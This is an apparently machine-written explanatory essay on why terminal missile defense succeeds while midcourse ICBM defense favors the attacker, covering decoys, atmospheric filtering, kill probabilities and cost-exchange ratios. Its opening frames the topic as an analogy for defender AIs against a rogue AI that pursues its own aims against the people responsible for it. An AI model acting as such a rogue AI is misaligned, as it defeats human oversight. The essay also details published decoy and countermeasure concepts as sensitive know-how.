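# Why terminal missile defense works while midcourse defense is judged to favor the attacker, and what this suggests for defender AIs against a rogue AI

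## What are the phases of missile defense, and what does offense-dominant mean?

Missile defense is the effort to destroy a missile or its warhead after launch and before it arrives. Armed forces have fielded many kinds, from guns on ships to rockets launched into space from silos in Alaska. Most protect against missiles that carry conventional explosives tens or hundreds of kilometers, sometimes a few thousand. A few are designed to stop the hardest target, the nuclear warheads of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have ranges above 5,500 km.

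Israel's Iron Dome, which fires at short-range rockets close to where they would land, destroys 80 to 90 percent of the rockets it engages, according to claims collected in the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). The same study expects far less from Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the US system meant to hit ICBM warheads in space, which will cost around $90 billion. Why does a defender do better with seconds to spare than with half an hour? The answer also bears on which of these contests people would face if they used defender AIs, which detect, block or repair harm done by other AI systems, against a rogue AI, which pursues its own aims against the will of the people responsible for it.

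### One missile from launch to impact

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts for the rest of its flight. A missile fired from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, about 11,000 km away.

During the boost phase, the missile's engines burn and produce a bright exhaust plume as it climbs. This phase lasts three to five minutes for current ICBMs. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) describes a typical missile with a range of 10,000 km that burns out after three minutes, when it is about 200 km up and already in space. An ICBM warhead travels at more than 7 km/s, about twenty times the speed of sound at sea level.

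The midcourse phase follows and lasts 20 to 30 minutes. The warhead separates from the rocket and rises to roughly 1,000 km before it starts to fall. The spent final stage, bits of insulation and any decoys travel with it. The terminal phase begins when these objects re-enter the atmosphere, about 100 km above the ground, and lasts a minute or less.

The Department of Defense's *The Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018) lists four jobs for the sensors: detection, tracking, discrimination and kill assessment. Discrimination means telling the warhead from everything else that travels with it, and kill assessment means confirming, after the intercept attempt, that the shot worked. How hard each job is depends heavily on the missile's phase of flight.

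In the boost phase, a missile is easy to detect but hard to reach in time. Infrared satellites pick up the plume within a minute of launch, and the warhead is still attached to the rocket, so the defense doesn't have to sort through a cloud of objects. But an interceptor on land, at sea or in the air typically has to start within about 500 km of the collision point, fly at 5 km/s or more, and leave less than a minute after the satellites detect the launch. It must then find the rocket body in the glare of the exhaust. Wright points out that even a clean hit may leave the warhead intact, so that it falls short of its target and explodes somewhere else. The United States is developing orbital boost-phase interceptors but has none in service.

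GMD shows what the midcourse version of the job looks like. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. The American Physical Society describes an engagement step by step:

1. Satellites and forward radars detect the launch.
2. Large ground radars track the group of objects that the missile releases, which engineers call the threat cloud.
3. A more precise radar, if one is in position, tries to work out which object is the warhead.
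4. Controllers fire one or more interceptors toward a predicted meeting point.
5. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a craft 1.4 m long with an infrared sensor and small thrusters. Its computer compares the sensor's readings with a stored description of the warhead, chooses an object and steers into its path.
6. Radar and satellite sensors try to confirm the kill.

The fifth step leaves very little time. The kill vehicle's sensor detects the objects only about one minute before impact, as points, and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. The sixth step matters because, with 20 minutes or more available, a defender could in principle fire, check the result and fire again only after a miss. But the satellite sensors were not designed to tell a destroyed warhead from a destroyed decoy, and the United States has never tested GMD in this shoot-look-shoot mode.

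In the terminal phase, the air helps the defender tell warheads from decoys, because it slows light objects far more than heavy ones. But the American Physical Society estimates that the atmosphere strips light decoys away from an ICBM warhead only in the last ten seconds or so before it explodes. An interceptor that averages 3 km/s covers 30 km in ten seconds, so a battery that waits for the decoys to fall away has to stand very close to whatever it protects. Shorter-range missiles are easier to intercept because they are slower. Those with a range of about 1,000 km travel at about 3 km/s, and the homemade rockets that Israel built Iron Dome to stop travel at only about 1 km/s.

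### Ways to kill, and how much ground to cover

Interceptors destroy their targets in one of two ways. Some, such as Israel's Arrow 2, carry a fragmentation warhead, which explodes nearby and throws metal at the target. If Arrow 2 doesn't hit the incoming missile directly, the warhead explodes within 40 to 50 m of it, according to *Arrow 2 (Israel)*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

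The alternative is hit-to-kill, which means destroying the target by colliding with it. This needs no explosive, because at 7 km/s each kilogram of metal carries about six times the energy that a kilogram of TNT releases. But it does require precision, since GMD's kill vehicle has to strike an object only about a meter long.

Interceptors can work by direct collision in the air as well as in space. CSIS's *David's Sling (Israel)* records that David's Sling, another Israeli system, does so at heights of up to 15 km. Arrow 2 uses fragments, at heights of up to 50 km.

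Missile defenses also differ in how much ground they cover. Point defense protects one small site, such as an air base, while area defense protects a region or a whole country. CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)* lists the coverage of one Iron Dome battery as up to 150 square kilometers, equal to a square about 12 km on a side. That figure applies to rockets with a range of 15 km, and Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) adds that the protected area grows with the range of the attacking rocket. Covering the United States at 150 square kilometers per battery would take more than 60,000 batteries. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* notes that GMD covers all fifty states and Canada from two sites. It can do so because its interceptors reach about 7.2 km/s and have many minutes to reach their targets.

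The size of the country matters too. The Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S.-Israel Strategic Cooperation* describes Arrow as an "area" defense for Israel's entire population, and Israel is about as big as New Jersey. The same interceptors would protect only a small part of Texas.

The table lists nine systems, roughly from the lowest to the highest point of interception. The first, Phalanx, is a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last resort. The Arrow 3 entry is based on CSIS's *Arrow 3 (Israel)*. The entries for the American missile systems are based mainly on the *Defense Primer* (2024) from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research staff of the US Congress. The THAAD entry also draws on a later CRS paper (2026).

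| System | Height of interception | Area defended | Intended threat | How it kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx (US) | Close to the surface | One ship or a small base | Anti-ship missiles and aircraft; on land, rockets and mortar shells | Gunfire |
| Iron Dome (Israel) | Low in the atmosphere | Up to 150 square km per battery | Short-range rockets, artillery shells, drones | Fragments |
| Patriot PAC-3 (US) | Within the atmosphere | A military base or airfield | Aircraft, cruise missiles, shorter-range ballistic missiles | Collision |
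| David's Sling (Israel) | Up to 15 km | Part of a country; interceptor range 40–300 km | Short-range ballistic missiles, large rockets, cruise missiles | Collision |
| Arrow 2 (Israel) | Up to 50 km | Much of a small country; interceptor range 100 km | Short- and medium-range ballistic missiles | Fragments |
| THAAD (US) | Inside and outside the atmosphere | More than Patriot; interceptor range 150–200 km | Short-, medium- and some intermediate-range ballistic missiles | Collision |
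| Arrow 3 (Israel) | In space | A country the size of Israel | Medium-range ballistic missiles | Collision |
| SM-3 (US, mainly on Aegis warships) | In space | A region | Short- to intermediate-range ballistic missiles | Collision |
| GMD (US) | In space | All fifty states and Canada | A limited ICBM attack from North Korea or Iran | Collision |

Arrow 3 and SM-3 don't fit neatly into the usual contrast between terminal and midcourse defense. Both hit their targets in space, as GMD does, and the US Navy has fired SM-3s in combat since April 2024. But their targets are slower than ICBM warheads and have so far carried conventional explosives. The height of the intercept, the speed of the target, the area to be defended and the damage from a single miss all change together from the top of the table to the bottom.

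### What offense-dominant means

The claim that midcourse defense favors the attacker is a claim about cost at the margin. Suppose the attacker adds one more unit of attack. It might be a missile, a warhead, or a decoy good enough that the defender has to shoot at it. The defender must now spend something to get back to the level of protection it had before. The cost-exchange ratio compares the two sums:

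cost-exchange ratio = defender's extra spending ÷ attacker's extra spending

A contest is offense-dominant when the ratio is above one, meaning the attacker can restore its ability to get through for less than the defender spends to stop it.

GMD's interceptors cost about $70 million each, and the plan is to fire four or five at every object that might be the warhead. Each convincing decoy therefore makes the defender spend another $280 million to $350 million on interceptors. An aluminum-coated balloon released next to the warhead may be convincing enough.

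The American Physical Society notes that which side has the advantage at a given moment depends on the resources each is prepared to devote, as well as on the cost ratio. A defender that spends five dollars for every dollar the attacker spends can still keep up if it is ten times richer and cares enough to spend the money, and the United States is vastly richer than North Korea. But when the ratio is bad, each further round of buildup costs the defender more than the attacker, and the attacker can decide whether there is another round.

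Missiles can be intercepted even when the contest is offense-dominant, though people often take the term to mean they can't. GMD, for example, has destroyed its target in 11 of 20 tests. The outcome also depends on how much each interception costs. A defense could hit nearly everything it fired at and still lose if each hit cost too much, and a defense with cheap enough interceptors could win even if half of them missed.

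The term also doesn't mean that attack is justified or that governments should prefer offense. A state may accept that the cost ratio is poor and buy the defense anyway. The Pentagon's 2022 Missile Defense Review, for instance, says homeland defense should reassure allies and make an enemy doubt that a small strike would succeed. A cost ratio cannot show whether these political purposes are worth the money.

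### Who holds the usual judgment, and who disputes it

Most independent studies by physicists conclude that midcourse defense favors the attacker. The American Physical Society's study group considered attacks with one and with ten North Korean ICBMs. It judged that the capabilities of current US systems are low and will probably stay low for the next 15 years. Wright, a physicist at MIT, says midcourse countermeasures remain an unsolved problem after decades of work, for both ground-based and space-based interceptors. In 2012, a committee of the US National Academies harshly criticized GMD's cost-effectiveness, but recommended a redesigned midcourse system with better radars and interceptors.

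The main dissenter is the Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon body that develops these systems. Its director, Collins (2026), told a House subcommittee in April that GMD had received improvements in discrimination, and that the Space Force had accepted a new radar in Alaska built for that task. He also promised a new interceptor in 2030 that would carry several kill vehicles and lower the cost of each kill. His case for GMD relies on these upgrades, including the interceptor, which has not yet flown. The combat successes he cited were by Aegis, THAAD, Patriot and the Israeli systems, so they are weak evidence about GMD.

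Outside government, advocates of homeland defense include the companies that build it. Lockheed Martin, the contractor for the new GMD interceptor, has an obvious interest in promoting such systems. Its article *Extending the Shield Upward* argues that interceptors in space would change the economics of defense by striking in the boost phase, when one shot can destroy several warheads. But the article also concedes that interception becomes dramatically harder once the missile has released its payload, which is close to what the physicists say.

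The two camps have also agreed for years that US missile defense is neither intended for nor capable of protecting the homeland against Russian or Chinese missiles, as the Congressional Research Service states. Golden Dome, the program that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is more ambitious, and Collins now speaks of sensors for use against "peer" adversaries as well. For the systems already in place, the two camps disagree about North Korea, mainly about how good its decoys and other countermeasures would be. The Pentagon's testing office says GMD can stop a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures, but the physicists expect North Korea to use better ones.

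## Why do decoys work in space but fail in the air?

Gravity is the only force acting on an object coasting in space, and it accelerates light and heavy objects equally. If a missile releases a half-kilogram balloon and a one-tonne warhead at the same speed and direction, the two travel together for the whole midcourse phase. Even if a radar tracks both to the nearest meter, the tracks won't show which one is heavy.

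Air changes this. The drag force on an object is ½ρv²CA, where ρ is the density of the air, v the object's speed, A the area it presents to the flow and C its drag coefficient, a number that depends on shape. Dividing the force by the object's mass m gives its deceleration:

a = ρv² / (2β), where β = m / (CA)

The ballistic coefficient, β, is large for objects that are heavy relative to their frontal area. A balloon 3 m wide that weighs 14 kg has a β of about 1 kg/m², and a slender modern warhead has one of about 10,000 kg/m². The table shows how quickly the air slows each one at 7 km/s, using air densities from the US Standard Atmosphere.

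| Height | Air density (kg/m³) | Balloon's deceleration (m/s²) | Warhead's deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 0.00000056 | 14 | 0.0014 |
| 80 km | 0.000018 | 450 | 0.045 |
| 60 km | 0.00031 | 7,600 | 0.76 |

At 100 km, air drag on the balloon already exceeds its weight. The 60 km figure for the balloon is hypothetical, because no balloon would still be moving at 7 km/s there. On a typical ICBM path, which slopes down at about 23 degrees, the balloon would lose an eighth of its speed by 80 km, half by 70 km and more than nine-tenths by 60 km. The warhead would pass 60 km at almost its original speed, with the balloon many kilometers behind. Engineers call this separation atmospheric filtering.

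By this estimate, the air exposes a balloon at around 80 km, roughly half a minute before the warhead lands. The American Physical Society allows only the last ten seconds or so. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of decoy, since a light decoy can still have a high β. A slender 3 kg cone with a base 20 cm across and a drag coefficient of 0.1 has a β of about 1,000. It doesn't brake as hard as the balloon did at 80 km until it is down to 30 km, about fifteen seconds before impact. The radar then needs a few seconds to measure the slowing, and the crew or computer needs time to order a launch. That leaves about ten seconds for the interceptor's whole flight, unless the defender launches before knowing which object to hit.

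In principle, a good radar could notice drag much higher up. *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) calculated that at a height of 250 km, a half-kilogram balloon 3 m wide would already be moving about 1 m/s slower than an identical balloon that held a warhead. Eleven physicists and engineers, convened by the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT, wrote the study to assess National Missile Defense, the plan from which GMD grew.

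The group found that this early hint would come too late for interceptors that cover a continent. An interceptor from North Dakota would need at least 6.5 minutes to reach a warhead descending on San Francisco, so it would have to launch while the balloons were still about 1,050 km up. The kill vehicle was also designed to work only above about 130 km, so the defender would have to identify the warhead and redirect the interceptor before the air was thick enough to separate the balloons from the warhead clearly. The attacker could also hide the first traces of drag by spinning the balloons. The surface of a 3 m balloon spinning once a second moves at nearly 10 m/s, which would mask a speed difference of 1 m/s in the radar signal.

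### What radar and infrared sensors see in space

The simplest decoy is a light shell or balloon in the warhead's shape, which may weigh only a few kilograms including the gear that releases it. To match the warhead on radar, it must return an equally strong echo and wobble about its axis in the same way. It must also glow like a warhead in infrared. This may take a small heater, because a thin shell settles at a new temperature within minutes, while a heavy warhead's temperature hardly changes during the flight. One measurable mismatch is enough to expose the decoy, so the attacker has to anticipate every possible mismatch.

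The attacker can get around that problem by giving the decoys slightly different lengths, nose shapes and surface coatings, so that every object has its own radar echo and temperature. The defender usually knows only roughly what an enemy warhead looks like, so it can't tell which object is the warhead. Good intelligence about the real warhead, especially measurements from the enemy's own flight tests, would make this trick less effective.

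Sessler and colleagues worked out a third method in the most detail: anti-simulation, in which the attacker disguises the warhead as a decoy. The attacker puts the warhead inside a balloon of aluminum-coated plastic, and the missile releases it along with many empty balloons. Radar waves can't pass through the metal, so a radar detects the balloons but not what is inside them.

Infrared sensors are harder for the attacker to fool, because a warm warhead can heat its balloon. In daylight, the attacker can easily hide this effect. About 10,000 watts of sunlight fall on a balloon 3 m wide, far more than the heat that passes between warhead and balloon, so the balloon's temperature depends mostly on its paint. Varying the share of the aluminum painted white from 21 to 26 percent across the balloons would spread their temperatures over about 10°C around room temperature, enough to hide the warhead's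 effect.

At night an empty balloon cools to about −93°C. A balloon with a foil-covered warhead inside would stay about seven degrees warmer, which might expose the warhead. The group suggested that the attacker could either give the warhead a polished silver finish and paint the whole balloon white, which would cut the difference to half a degree, or put a small heater in each empty balloon. Movement might also expose the warhead, since a loose one would knock against the balloon's skin. The attacker could tie it in place with strings and put similar strings in the empty balloons.

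These decoys can be made from ordinary materials. In the 1960s NASA orbited aluminum-and-plastic balloons 3.7 m wide that folded into a package 28 cm long. Sessler and colleagues estimated that a missile could carry as many as 100 of the lightest balloons alongside a one-tonne nuclear warhead. They also considered an attack with two warheads and 500 decoys against all 250 interceptors then planned. If the sensors couldn't tell the objects apart, the chance of at least one warhead getting through would be 75% or higher.

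Chaff works mainly against radar. It consists of fine conducting wires cut to half the radar's wavelength, about 1.5 cm for the X-band radars that make the most detailed measurements. Half a kilogram contains millions of strands. If the warhead has a shape that reflects little, each strand returns about as strong an echo as the warhead. A missile can therefore release many chaff clouds and hide the warhead in one of them. The wires don't fool infrared sensors, so the attacker would also need to add flares or put a heated plastic balloon in each cloud that has no warhead. Small transmitters can also hide a warhead from radar by sending back the same amplified echo from the warhead and every decoy. Their electronics would fit into light, narrow cones that have little air resistance.

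A missile's own wreckage can also help hide its warhead. If the attacker breaks up the last rocket stage, radar picks up many fragments of different sizes, and infrared sensors see many warm points. But pieces of tank wall are thin and irregular. They tumble, and they heat or cool much faster than a solid warhead, so a defender with several minutes to watch could rule many of them out. The method is cheap. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* traces it to US Air Force experiments in 1958, and reports that the Air Force first judged it impractical but later adopted it for several liquid-fueled ICBMs.

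An attacker can hide a warhead without decoys by covering it with a thin shroud chilled by liquid nitrogen to −196°C, which cuts its infrared glow by a factor of at least a million. Ground radars may still track the warhead, but the kill vehicle steers by infrared and would have nothing to steer toward. Reflected sunlight or infrared from the Earth could reveal the shroud, so the attacker has to point it carefully. A small radar on the kill vehicle might also find it.

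The attacker has to top up the shroud's liquid nitrogen shortly before launch. In 2000 this seemed a minor problem, because North Korea's missiles burned liquid fuel and needed hours of preparation anyway. But North Korea has since built solid-fuel ICBMs, whose main advantage is that they can launch quickly, and topping up a shroud would reduce some of that advantage.

Nuclear blackout interferes with the defender's sensors without disguising the warhead. A nuclear explosion at high altitude knocks electrons off the atoms in the thin air, and the resulting charged cloud absorbs and bends radar waves. Infrared sensors pointed toward it pick up a bright glow. The attacker can plan such an explosion, or the defender can cause one by hitting a warhead that then goes off. The defender can tell that it has happened and can try to look around the cloud, wait for it to fade, or use shorter radar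 wavelengths, which pass through more easily. The attacker mainly gives up a warhead, which matters much more to a country with a few dozen than to one with thousands.

### Waiting for the air: Nike Zeus, Nike-X and Sprint

American engineers ran into the decoy problem before they had a working defense. Nike Zeus, which the US Army and Bell Laboratories developed in the late 1950s, was a large interceptor built to carry a 400-kiloton nuclear warhead and intercept its target above the atmosphere. In July 1962 a Zeus fired from Kwajalein, in the Pacific, passed within about 2 km of a dummy warhead from an Atlas ICBM, which was close enough to count as a success for a nuclear-armed interceptor.

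But Zeus was so slow that, to meet a warhead at a useful height, it had to launch while the decoys were still in space. Its mechanically steered radars could also follow only a few objects at once. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, declined to deploy it and backed a redesign called Nike-X.

Nike-X had radars that steered their beams electronically and could follow many objects. It kept an improved Zeus for long-range shots and added Sprint, a cone-shaped missile about 8 m long that accelerated at around 100 times the force of gravity and passed 3 km/s within about five seconds. Sprint was so fast that its launch could wait until the air had slowed the light decoys. It would then use a small nuclear explosion in the lower atmosphere to destroy whatever was still falling fast.

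The Soviet Union also defended Moscow with interceptors that worked inside the atmosphere. According to Dietz, Fetter and colleagues (2000), in *Response to Uzi Rubin's "Comments on the UCS Report on Countermeasures"*, this was one reason the United States and Britain had little use for the 2000 study's balloon decoys. Light balloons would not have survived in the atmosphere, and even in space a single nuclear interceptor could have destroyed several at once.

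The price of waiting is the area that each battery can protect, which a simple estimate shows:

defended area ≈ π × (interceptor's average speed × flight time)²

An interceptor that flies for ten seconds at 3 km/s can reach 30 km, so one site can cover about 2,800 square kilometers. This estimate favors the defender because it lets the interceptor arrive at the moment the warhead explodes. If the defender wants to destroy the warhead five seconds earlier, when it is still about 5 km up, the reach falls to 15 km and the area to about 700 square kilometers, roughly the size of Singapore. Protecting the 48 contiguous US states would then take more than 11,000 sites.

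The area an interceptor can protect grows with the square of the time it has, so a decoy can help the attacker even if the air eventually exposes it. The air exposes plain balloons at 80 km, which would give the same interceptor nearly thirty seconds and let it protect up to nine times as much ground as it could with ten. If the attacker uses narrow cones instead of balloons, the defender can no longer protect most of that ground. It can still protect a missile base or a command post, but not a whole country.

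### How hard are good decoys to build?

The physics of light decoys in space is not seriously disputed. Uzi Rubin, who had run Israel's Arrow program, circulated a critique of the Sessler study in July 2000. As Dietz and colleagues quote it, his team checked some of the key calculations and found them "entirely correct if somewhat conservative." He objected that the countermeasures were easy to conceive but hard to build. A warhead has to be bolted and wired to its rocket, which makes it hard to enclose in a sealed balloon. The balloon must also be protected during launch and kept from tearing on the warhead afterward.

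The reply offers a design for each problem. Three mounting posts would pass through holes in the balloon, with springy flaps that close when the posts withdraw, like the valve of an air mattress. A protective cover, of a kind North Korea had already flown in 1998, would shield the balloon during the climb. Strings would hold the warhead steady. The designs are plausible, but they exist only on paper, and Rubin's point was that hardware goes wrong in ways a design doesn't reveal.

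His view has some historical support. CSIS argues that the public debate relies too heavily on one assessment from a quarter-century ago, evidently the Sessler study, and too little on what happened when governments tried to build countermeasures. The United States began serious work on them in the late 1950s, yet by 1967 only its Titan II missiles carried dedicated countermeasures. In flight tests, an early chaff dispenser for the Minuteman missile failed to screen the warhead fully. By 1978 the main US program had spent $1.9 billion, or $9.4 billion in 2024 money.

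Soviet engineers had similar trouble when they tried three countermeasures against their own experimental defense in 1961. The radar operators could tell the inflatable decoys from the warhead, a second device didn't open, and new radar pulses defeated the jammer. The engineers made twelve more flights by 1963. A state commission praised the projects, but CSIS says it is unclear whether those flights counted as successes.

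Much of this money went toward a harder task than fooling GMD. American designers had to plan for Soviet interceptors both inside and above the atmosphere, so they needed decoys that could survive reentry and keep falling like warheads. North Korea would need only light decoys that work in a vacuum. So the record is better evidence that first attempts at decoys fail than that simple balloons cost billions.

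Either side of the debate can cite Britain's Chevaline system, which CSIS calls troubled. Sessler and colleagues report that it put its warheads and heavy decoys inside balloons, released many empty balloons with them, and used small thrusters to make up for drag. This is hard to reconcile with the later claim by Dietz and colleagues that Britain had not used anti-simulation of the kind they described. If the reports are right, a medium-sized power did build such a system, but only with great difficulty.

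Flight testing is the main point still in dispute. Rubin expected the United States to learn about new countermeasures through spies or by watching an enemy's tests, and to improve its defense in response. Dietz and colleagues answered that an attacker could test balloons in ground facilities and, where useful, from aircraft, and would avoid flight tests because the United States could observe them. But an attacker who skips flight tests has to rely on a balloon that has never inflated in space beside a real warhead. If the balloon tears or fails to open, the warhead may stand out. The defender, meanwhile, can't prepare for decoys it has never seen and can't assume that they will fail.

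The people making these judgments also overlap. Wright and Steve Fetter both belonged to the 2000 group, and Fetter later served on the American Physical Society's panel, so the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

A more independent view came from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government and had full access to the Missile Defense Agency's information. JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010) accepts that an attacker with reasonable time, money and skill can in principle field countermeasures that the defender can't handle at any reasonable marginal cost. But it also finds that much remains to be learned about how feasible and effective such countermeasures are in practice. That uncertainty still applies to North Korea. The American Physical Society reports that US intelligence believes the country has probably developed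 countermeasures, but North Korea has not yet shown them in a long-range missile test.

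## How do numbers and costs decide the contest?

Every decoy that the defender can't rule out uses up some of GMD's 44 interceptors. Simple probability shows how quickly they run out.

Dean Wilkening's *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (1999) treats each shot like the toss of a weighted coin. Suppose one interceptor destroys its target with probability p, and so misses with probability 1 − p. If the shots are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. That gives:

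chance of destroying one warhead = 1 − (1 − p)^n

To stop W warheads, the defense has to succeed W times in a row:

chance of stopping all W warheads = [1 − (1 − p)^n]^W

If each interceptor has a probability p = 0.55 of destroying its target, four shots all miss 4% of the time, so the defense has a 96% chance of destroying any one warhead. This value of p matches GMD's 11 hits in 20 tests, but it is only illustrative, because nobody knows what p would be in a real attack. Against ten North Korean missiles with one warhead each, the defender fires 40 of its 44 interceptors and has about a 66% chance of stopping all ten.

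If each warhead also comes with five decoys that the defender can't tell from the real thing, the 44 interceptors face 60 objects. The defender can fire once at 44 of them and has to ignore the other 16. The chance that all ten warheads are among the 44 is 3.3%, and the chance that ten single shots all hit is 0.55^10, or 0.25%. Multiplying these gives the defender about one chance in 12,000 of stopping all ten warheads, and on average six get through.

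Better interceptors would hardly help. Even if every shot hit, the defender would stop all ten warheads only 3.3% of the time, because it would still have to ignore 16 of the 60 objects. If each shot had a 55% chance of hitting, getting back to a 66% chance of stopping all ten would take four shots at each of the 60 objects, or 240 interceptors. Wilkening regards four shots per target as a reasonable upper limit, since a defense can handle only so many interceptors in flight at once.

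Much larger defenses have the same problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that in May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office priced a notional national system that included three midcourse sites with 60 interceptors each. Those 180 interceptors could take four shots at each of 45 objects. A single missile would release more than twice that many objects if it carried the 100 light balloons that Sessler and colleagues thought possible.

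### Failures that every shot shares

The formula assumes that one miss says nothing about the next. That is often wrong. If the radar loses a warhead, or the sensors mistake it for a decoy, all four shots fail together. Wilkening adds a term for this:

chance of destroying one warhead = T × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

T is the chance of avoiding any failure that would spoil every shot at a given warhead. Lowering T from 1 to 0.9 cuts the chance of stopping all ten warheads from 66% to 23%. Even an unlimited number of interceptors would raise that chance only to 0.9^10, or 35%. A defender needs a T of at least 0.978 to have an 80% chance of stopping all ten, however many interceptors it buys. Wilkening thought good sensors might reach 0.95 or even 0.99 against simple missiles, but left open what they would achieve against countermeasures.

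A design fault in the interceptors is worse because it can make the shots at every warhead fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every interceptor has the same fatal flaw. The chance of stopping all ten warheads falls only to 59%, which looks better than 23%, but there is now a 10% chance that all ten get through. That outcome would be practically impossible if the shots were independent.

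Engineers try to reduce shared failures by building defenses in layers, each with its own sensors and interceptors. If each of two layers destroys 97% of the warheads that reach it, together they destroy 99.9%, and could stop every warhead in an attack of 100 about nine times in ten. But this works only if the layers fail for different reasons. In Wilkening's example of a regional defense against 100 warheads, failures that affect both layers have to stay below about 0.1%. He notes that there are few ways to check this under realistic wartime conditions.

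### Sorting the objects and shooting twice

Even imperfect discrimination between warheads and decoys helps a great deal. Suppose the sensors correctly flag 95% of warheads and wrongly flag 20% of decoys. They then flag about 20 of the 60 objects, so the defender can take two shots at each flagged object. The chance of stopping all ten warheads rises from one in 12,000 to about 6%, but more than two warheads still get through on average.

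If the defender makes its sensors stricter about what counts as a warhead, it wastes fewer interceptors on decoys but lets more real warheads pass without a shot. With a more lenient setting, it catches nearly every warhead but soon runs out of interceptors. A defender that knows little about the enemy's warhead has to be lenient, which makes the decoys more effective.

Shoot-look-shoot also saves interceptors, because the defender fires again only at the targets that survived. With time for four rounds and a reliable check, the defender would use about 17 interceptors on average against ten warheads, instead of 40, and would still have a 96% chance of destroying each warhead.

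Decoys remove most of this benefit. With 60 objects and 44 interceptors, the defender has nothing left for a second round. If it starts with more interceptors, it still has to keep shooting at every decoy that survives. A decoy may also be harder to hit than a warhead. Wilkening assumes in one calculation that a shot is a third as likely to destroy a decoy as a warhead. As decoys become more numerous and harder to hit, the best shoot-look-shoot plan turns into firing every interceptor at once.

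Even without decoys, waiting to see whether the first interceptor hit leaves less time for the second, so it can't travel as far. Wilkening estimates that a shoot-look-shoot defense of the continental United States would need four to nine sites, each with enough interceptors for a concentrated attack. He concludes that for a small national defense, the extra sites probably cancel out the savings.

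### How much leakage can the defender accept?

These calculations measure the chance of stopping every warhead, which Wilkening calls a very stringent criterion. The right criterion depends on what happens when a warhead gets through.

If Iron Dome faces 100 small rockets and p is still 0.55, three interceptors per rocket destroy 91% of them. The chance of stopping all 100 is only about one in 14,000, slightly worse than GMD's chance against ten warheads and fifty decoys. But the nine rockets that land each carry the equivalent of about 10 kg of TNT, by the American Physical Society's figure. They can kill people and wreck homes, but most of the city is unharmed. In the nuclear case, six warheads explode, and the society estimates that one over a major US city could kill a million people.

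One defense succeeds and the other fails because of how much damage each leak does, not because of p or the chance of a perfect result. Larger conventional missiles do an intermediate amount of damage. *Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025) estimates that Israel and its allies intercepted 70 to 80 percent of Iran's medium-range missiles in 2024. Israel could tolerate that result, but the same rate against ten nuclear warheads would let two or three through.

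A government doesn't need a near-perfect defense, though, if it only wants to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because then only some of its missiles have to survive. It can choose a few silos, the hardened underground shafts that hold the missiles, and use all its interceptors to protect those. Strategists call this preferential defense. If the government keeps its choice secret, the attacker doesn't know where to send extra warheads.

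Defending only some of the targets was part of the logic of Safeguard, the successor to Nike-X, which had 100 interceptors near 150 missile silos in North Dakota. Suppose the attacker sends two warheads at each silo, and every warhead that gets through destroys its target. Suppose also that each interceptor has a probability p = 0.55 of destroying the warhead it is fired at. Safeguard's interceptors carried nuclear explosives, so their real p was probably different, but 0.55 allows a direct comparison. If the defender picks 25 silos and fires two interceptors at each of the 50 warheads heading for them, 16 silos survive on average. If it instead fires one interceptor at each of 100 warheads chosen at random from the 300, only five survive on average.

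About 260 of the 300 warheads get through, a leakage of 87%. This would be a disaster as a defense of cities, but the defender still has 16 missiles to retaliate with, which may be enough to deter the attack.

Secrecy also helps the defender when the attacker adds warheads. If the attacker knew which 25 silos the defender had chosen to protect, it could aim a third warhead at each by adding only 25. Because it doesn't know, it has to add 150, one for every silo. The defender can then keep 16 silos intact with about 90 more interceptors, fewer than one per additional warhead. In the city example, the defender needed four interceptors for each additional warhead.

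American planners took the idea further around 1980. The Air Force wanted to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, or one for every 23. The Army proposed a short-range interceptor to protect only the shelter that held the missile. Since the attacker wouldn't know which shelter that was, it would have to aim a second warhead at each of the 23 to overcome one interception. The United States built neither the shelters nor the interceptors.

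Safeguard lasted only a few months. The Army declared it fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it. A full-scale Soviet attack would have overwhelmed its 100 interceptors. The defender could tolerate losing most of its silos, but the system could not work without its few large radars, which an attacker could strike first.

The tactic can also be used in midcourse defense. Cunningham (1989), in *Optimal Allocation and Effectiveness of Midcourse Interceptors in a Layered Defense*, considered it for interceptors that work in space. But the defender must then predict early where each warhead will land, and must still tell warheads from decoys. More recently, the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, has called for layered, preferential defenses of US nuclear forces, because China and Russia might together be able to attempt a disarming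 first strike. No government could openly defend its cities this way, however, because it would have to decide in secret which ones to lose.

### What each side pays

The cost-exchange ratio, which the US arms adviser Paul Nitze made a test for missile defense in the 1980s, depends heavily on which price is used. Even the $70 million price of a current GMD interceptor may be too low. *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) cites independent estimates of $90 million to $100 million for the newest version.

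The successor, the Next Generation Interceptor, has two very different prices, depending on whether development is included. The American Physical Society says each interceptor will cost more than half a billion dollars. Reif and Bugos break down a similar figure from the Pentagon's cost office, which calculated an average of $498 million each including development, but only $111 million to buy one of the 21 interceptors meant for service. The lower price is the right one for calculating the cost of answering one more unit of attack, because the Pentagon doesn't have to develop the interceptor again for each purchase. The higher price matters to a government that is still deciding whether to finish the program. That decision is still partly open. Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, reported in August that the interceptor had not yet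 reached its design review, after an 18-month delay over motor problems.

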